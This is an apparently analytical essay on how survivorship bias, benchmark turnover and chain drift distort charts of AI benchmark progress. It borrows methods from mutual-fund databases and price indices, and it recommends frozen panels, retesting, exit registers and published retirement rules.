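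Carhart (1997) reports in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* that other researchers found 0.8 and 1.4 points with different samples. The published version, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covers 2,071 American share funds, 725 of which had disappeared by the end of 1995. The lost funds had trailed the survivors by about 4 points a year. Leaving them out raised the average by only 0.07 points a year in one-year samples, but by about 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years.

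The bias grows with the length of the sample because companies seem to close funds after several bad years, not after one. Suppose they decide each year by looking at the last three years of returns. A return from the final year of the sample has counted in only one decision, while a return from ten years earlier counted in three. Most returns in a long sample therefore come from funds that survived all three decisions. A chart that covers many years of AI progress has also had more time to lose benchmarks than one that covers only a few.

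The effect of survivorship is harder to predict for statistics more complicated than an average. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown and colleagues, 1992) showed that it can make past performance seem to predict future performance when it doesn't. In the data of Carhart and colleagues, however, leaving out closed funds weakened the evidence that past performance predicts future performance. They conclude that the effect depends critically on the rule by which funds disappear, which is a reason to record the rule by which benchmarks disappear too.

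The usual way to avoid survivorship bias in fund data is to use a database that keeps defunct funds. The best known comes from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) and grew out of Carhart's dissertation. In April 2026 it had 75,445 entries, of which 45,481 (60%) were for funds or share classes that no longer existed (CRSP, 2026).

But a dataset has to keep results as well as names. In an early version of the database, Elton and colleagues found 154 small share funds that had existed at the end of 1976. The database had complete monthly returns for 93 of them and none for 51, of which 50 had merged or closed. Anyone who averaged the monthly returns would leave out those 51 funds without noticing. The table shows the effect for small and large funds together, assuming that, after adjustment for risk, survivors lost 0.13% a year and dead funds lost 2.88%.

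| | Funds | Share that died | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With complete monthly returns | 281 | 23% | −0.77% a year |
| All funds on the list | 342 | 37% | −1.13% a year |

The difference, 0.36 points, is about 40% as large as the bias from leaving out dead funds altogether. A list of dropped benchmarks with no later scores would have the same weakness. Elton and colleagues suggest that the easiest fix is to study only funds with more than $15 million at the start of the period, because nearly all of those have full records and researchers know a fund's size before they see its results. The conclusions then apply only to larger funds.

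### How price indices handle changing products

Price statisticians compare each product's price with its own price a month earlier, rather than comparing a shop's average prices, because the products on sale change. They call this matched-model comparison. To cover a longer period, they multiply the monthly changes together, which is called chaining. In this invented example, an expensive phone replaces a cheap one while the price of each phone falls by 10% a month.

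| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | $100 | $90 | not sold |
| Phone B | not sold | $200 | $180 |
| Average price | $100 | $145 | $180 |
| Change on phones sold in both months | | −10% | −10% |
| Chained index | 100 | 90 | 81 |

The average rises by 80%, although no phone became more expensive. The chained index falls by 19%, matching the fall in the price of any given phone.

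A compiler can treat benchmarks in the same way. Suppose the best model's score on an old benchmark rises from 60% in the first year to 80% in the second, after which the compiler drops that benchmark. The compiler also adds a new benchmark in the second year, on which the best score is 20% that year and 50% in the third. The average score falls from 60% to 50% and stays there, while the matched gains are 20 points and then 30. Adding these gains is crude because scores follow an S-curve, but it removes the false fall caused by changing the list of benchmarks.

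Matching doesn't restore products that have dropped out. The International Monetary Fund's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment* lists three possible sources of error in matched comparisons: missing items, an unrepresentative sample and new products. All three apply to benchmarks. In the earlier example where a compiler replaced stuck benchmarks after a year, the gain of 8.6 points a year was already matched, so chaining it would have carried the exaggeration forward from year to year.

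Chaining also adds an error of its own, known as chain drift. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* describes it as an index failing to return to its starting point after prices and quantities have done so. Suppose shoppers buy ten packs each of coffee and tea, at $10 a pack. In February coffee is on sale at $5 and they buy 30 packs of it. In March it costs $10 again. If each link uses the quantities of its first month, the index is

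(150 / 200) × (400 / 250) = 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2.

The index is up 20%, although March prices are the same as January prices. The sale lowered the index when coffee had a normal weight, and the end of the sale raised the index when coffee had a much larger weight.

Formulas that use the quantities of both months reduce the drift but don't remove it. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox tested this on 19 categories of supermarket goods in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*. Depending on whether they chained by week, month or quarter, their estimates of the price change differed by up to 30% with one of these formulas and, in the worst case, by more than 46,000% with a simpler one. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, treats drift as typical of data in which prices and quantities swing widely. One remedy is to estimate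 many periods together instead of link by link. The ECI likewise estimates its benchmarks together.

Benchmark chains drift when the errors in successive links are biased in the same direction. This could happen with the difficulty coefficient of Li and colleagues, since a model that won by luck could push it up at every update. A compiler can check for drift by running the first and latest models on one benchmark that suits both, then comparing the direct gain with the chained one. But after a few years there may be no such benchmark. Price indices have the same trade-off. Comparing prices with those of a fixed starting month avoids drift, but, as Ivancic and colleagues observe, old products keep disappearing and new ones appearing.

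### Following a fixed list of benchmarks

A frozen panel is a list of benchmarks that a compiler fixes in advance and follows to the end, whatever happens to the scores. Following the funds of 1976 worked the same way. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) explains that S&P Dow Jones Indices does something similar in its regular SPIVA scorecard. It divides the number of funds that survived and beat the market index by the number that existed at the start, so a fund that closed counts as having failed. In 2025, 79% of American funds that invest in large companies failed by this measure. Over 20 years, most of the failures in the main group of these funds were funds that had closed.

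Counting closed funds as failures is reasonable, because weak funds close more often. In the S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 23% of the worst quarter of American stock funds closed or merged within five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. A compiler of benchmarks has no such default assumption for missing results, but can report a range, whose width shows how much those results matter. Suppose a panel starts with 20 benchmarks. Three years later, models have mastered eight, five are still unsolved, and nobody has tested recent models on the other seven. Models have then mastered 62% of the benchmarks with current results. For the whole panel, the share is between 40% (if they would master none of the untested seven) and 75% (if they would master all seven).

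A frozen panel removes the bias from selective exit, but not from selective entry. If the compiler picks only benchmarks that developers already highlight, the panel reflects their preferences. Drawing at random from all benchmarks published in a given year would avoid this. The compiler may still need to exclude benchmarks that are too expensive or that a computer can't grade, but should do so before looking at any scores, as Elton and colleagues did when they chose funds by their size at the start.

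Every panel eventually saturates, and how long that takes depends on how hard its hardest benchmarks are. The table compares two invented panels of 40 benchmarks, assuming capability grows by 1 unit a year and every slope is 1. It shows how many benchmarks are in the middle range, where the best model scores between 12% and 88%.

| Year | Narrow panel (difficulties 0 to 2 units above the best model at the start) | Wide panel (0 to 8 units above) |
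|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow panel resembles the benchmarks that compilers usually choose, and it lasts only four years. The wide panel lasts ten, but three-quarters of its tests show almost nothing at the start. The compiler could save money by running the hardest tests only once a year, provided that this rule is set from the beginning.

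A fixed list of benchmarks cannot include kinds of work that nobody had thought of testing when the list began. It would therefore be sensible to start a new panel every year or two and keep the old ones running beside it. None of the main compilers described here has committed to this. The ECI keeps the old scores on mastered benchmarks, but its compilers have not committed to testing new models on them.

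### Retesting, and overlap before a benchmark leaves

Running current models on retired benchmarks is the most direct way to find out whether neglect has distorted a trend. The cost ranges from very little for a multiple-choice test to about $50 a game for GPT-5 on NetHack. This is still likely to be cheaper than building a new benchmark. On its podcast, Epoch AI discussed new benchmarks that cost millions of dollars to build.

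Retesting a random sample of dropped benchmarks takes less work than retesting all of them, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If scores had risen on 10 out of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In the earlier example of neglect, dropping stuck benchmarks exaggerated progress if scores later began to rise on fewer than about 43% of them. That threshold falls within the range, so the 20 retests would not show whether dropping the benchmarks had exaggerated or understated progress.

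Low scores on an old public benchmark are more trustworthy than high ones, which may come from leaked answers. If a new model scores high, someone should write a few fresh questions of the same type and check whether the model does well on those too.

Testing old models on a new benchmark extends its results back in time. It also gives a screened benchmark a fairer starting score, if the old models took no part in the screening. This can't be done once developers withdraw the old models. Open-weights models remain available, but most were behind the frontier. Some old models can't read images or long documents, and others would score too close to zero to be informative. Dataset compilers would do well to run new benchmarks on each model while it is still available.

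It is best to link two benchmarks while the old one is still in use. Price statisticians do this for products with an overlap method, which an IMF manual on export and import prices suggests when a replacement differs in quality. They record the prices of the old and new products side by side for a period, then follow the new product's price changes. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that switching to a replacement is easier for benchmarks than for training data, because a model can be tested on a new benchmark without retraining.

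A compiler should add the replacement while the old benchmark still distinguishes between current models, because models that score near the ceiling of one benchmark or the floor of the other link the two poorly. If the compiler has waited too long, weaker current models can help, since they may still score in the middle of the old benchmark's range.

An overlap means paying for two tests instead of one. Benchmarks that left the Intelligence Index had stayed for a median of nine months, so three months of overlap would add about a third to the cost of testing a typical one. The method also gives misleading results if leaked answers have raised scores on the old benchmark, because linking the two carries the error over to the new one.

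### A public register of entries and exits

CRSP's database has one field for whether a fund is dead and another for the reason. Most of the reason codes would suit benchmarks with little change.

| CRSP's code for a fund | Possible entry for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Merged, with the number of the fund that took over | Replaced, with the name of its successor |
| Liquidated | Retired by the compiler as mastered, faulty or too expensive |
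| Removed at the fund's request | Withdrawn by its authors |
| Probably merged, probably liquidated | Probably mastered, with the last score |
| Unknown | Not tested since a given date |

The codes for doubtful cases are the most useful part, because they let a reader distinguish a benchmark that models mastered from one that fell out of use, which a blank cell can't do. CRSP uses them only for older funds, whose fate somebody had to reconstruct slowly from printed directories. Carhart and colleagues found exact dates for only 475 of their 725 lost funds and had no returns for 53. Elton and colleagues later found that about half of the merger dates in the database were inaccurate. Recording an exit when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it later.

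Neglect is the difficult case to record, because nobody decides to stop using the benchmark. A register therefore needs an automatic rule, such as labelling a benchmark "not tested since" when it has had no new result from a frontier model for 12 months. This works only if the compiler records every result, not just new high scores.

Keeping a register takes little besides someone's time. It doesn't correct a trend by itself, since it records reasons rather than the missing scores, and a compiler may give a convenient reason instead of the real one. Each entry should therefore include facts that others can check: the best scores when the benchmark entered and left the dataset, the estimated ceiling, the version of the questions and the date of the last test.

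### Results by year of entry

A chart can also plot each year's new benchmarks as a separate line. In the earlier example where the average stayed at 50% whatever the pace of progress, each line would rise, and readers could see how fast. The hidden slowdown would appear as a bend in the lines for older benchmarks. If screening had produced a false first gain, each year's line would show the same early jump.

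These lines need a true starting date. CRSP warns that some private investment funds may add their earlier returns to the record when they open to the public. Only the successful ones open, so the added histories are better than average. A similar problem arises when a benchmark is added to a dataset after becoming popular, along with two years of old scores. The simplest precaution is to plot results that predate the benchmark's entry in a different style and leave them out of the average.

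Splitting the data by the year benchmarks enter leaves few benchmarks in each group. If ten enter in a year and six test coding, that year's trend line mostly reflects progress in coding. The lines for two years may also differ because the same progress raises scores more on one year's benchmarks than on the other's, so only a change in slope within one line is good evidence that the pace of progress changed.

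### Published rules for retiring benchmarks

In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues proposed a formal procedure for deprecating benchmarks, meaning no longer using them to evaluate current and future models. They list seven grounds: saturation, leaked answers, unbalanced data, a high rate of wrong answers, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has changed. They say the list should be refined through precedent, like case law, and they set no numerical thresholds.

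The procedure for retiring a benchmark has three stages. Reviewers first assess the benchmark regularly, and their decisions can be appealed. They then publish a report with the reasons, the timetable, the recommended alternative and advice on how to read past results. Finally, they notify users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared. Retirement can be partial, in which case the benchmark drops its leaked or faulty questions and continues under a new version number. If the benchmark's creators have lost interest or run out of money, a government body or industry group can issue the notice instead. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep lists of these notices for safety-critical tests.

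The version numbers and the advice on old results are the most valuable parts for a trend dataset. But none of the seven grounds covers a benchmark that people abandon because models make no progress on it, so the procedure would document mastered and faulty benchmarks much better than neglected ones. The procedure could also hinder a frozen panel, which exists to keep testing new models on old benchmarks. A panel would have to rely on the proposal's exception for authorised use in research and archiving.

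A replacement benchmark can be short-lived. The paper's sample reports are fictional notices based on real faults, and one retires part of the original SWE-bench from November 2025 in favour of SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified about three months after that date.

No compiler seems to follow the whole procedure, though several do parts of it. Artificial Analysis dates its changes and gives reasons for some removals. Epoch AI keeps SWE-bench Verified on its site with a warning label. OpenAI's announcement about that benchmark came closest to a full report, with evidence, a recommendation and a named alternative, but it included no appeal process or notice period. San Joaquin and colleagues want outside bodies to be able to act, perhaps because they think developers have little incentive to retire benchmarks that make their own models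 look good.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers write rules for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark when they design it. Rules written before the first results are harder to adjust to fit those results. The rules should also cover what happens if scores stay low. In that case, it would be most useful for a trend dataset to keep testing once a year.

### Checks for a reader of a progress chart

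Few charts come with a panel or a register, but a reader can usually find some of the following in the notes or version history.

1. **When did each benchmark enter, and what did the best model score then?** If most of them entered recently, the early part of the line rests on a few old ones or on scores that someone added later.
2. **What has left, and at what score?** If the chart doesn't list its exits, look for an older edition and compare. After a low last score, only a new test can fill the gap.
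3. **Are the questions the same at both ends of the line?** Check the version numbers, and whether the testing software changed.
4. **Does the claim rest on a level?** If so, look past the average to the scores on benchmarks that were there throughout.
5. **Does it rest on a gain?** Check that the gain comes from the same benchmarks at both dates, and that it isn't mostly the first jump after launch. If newer benchmarks rise faster than older ones did, ask whether they cover a narrower range.
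6. **Does it rest on lifespan?** Count the time from a fixed low score to a fixed high one, and include the benchmarks that never got there.
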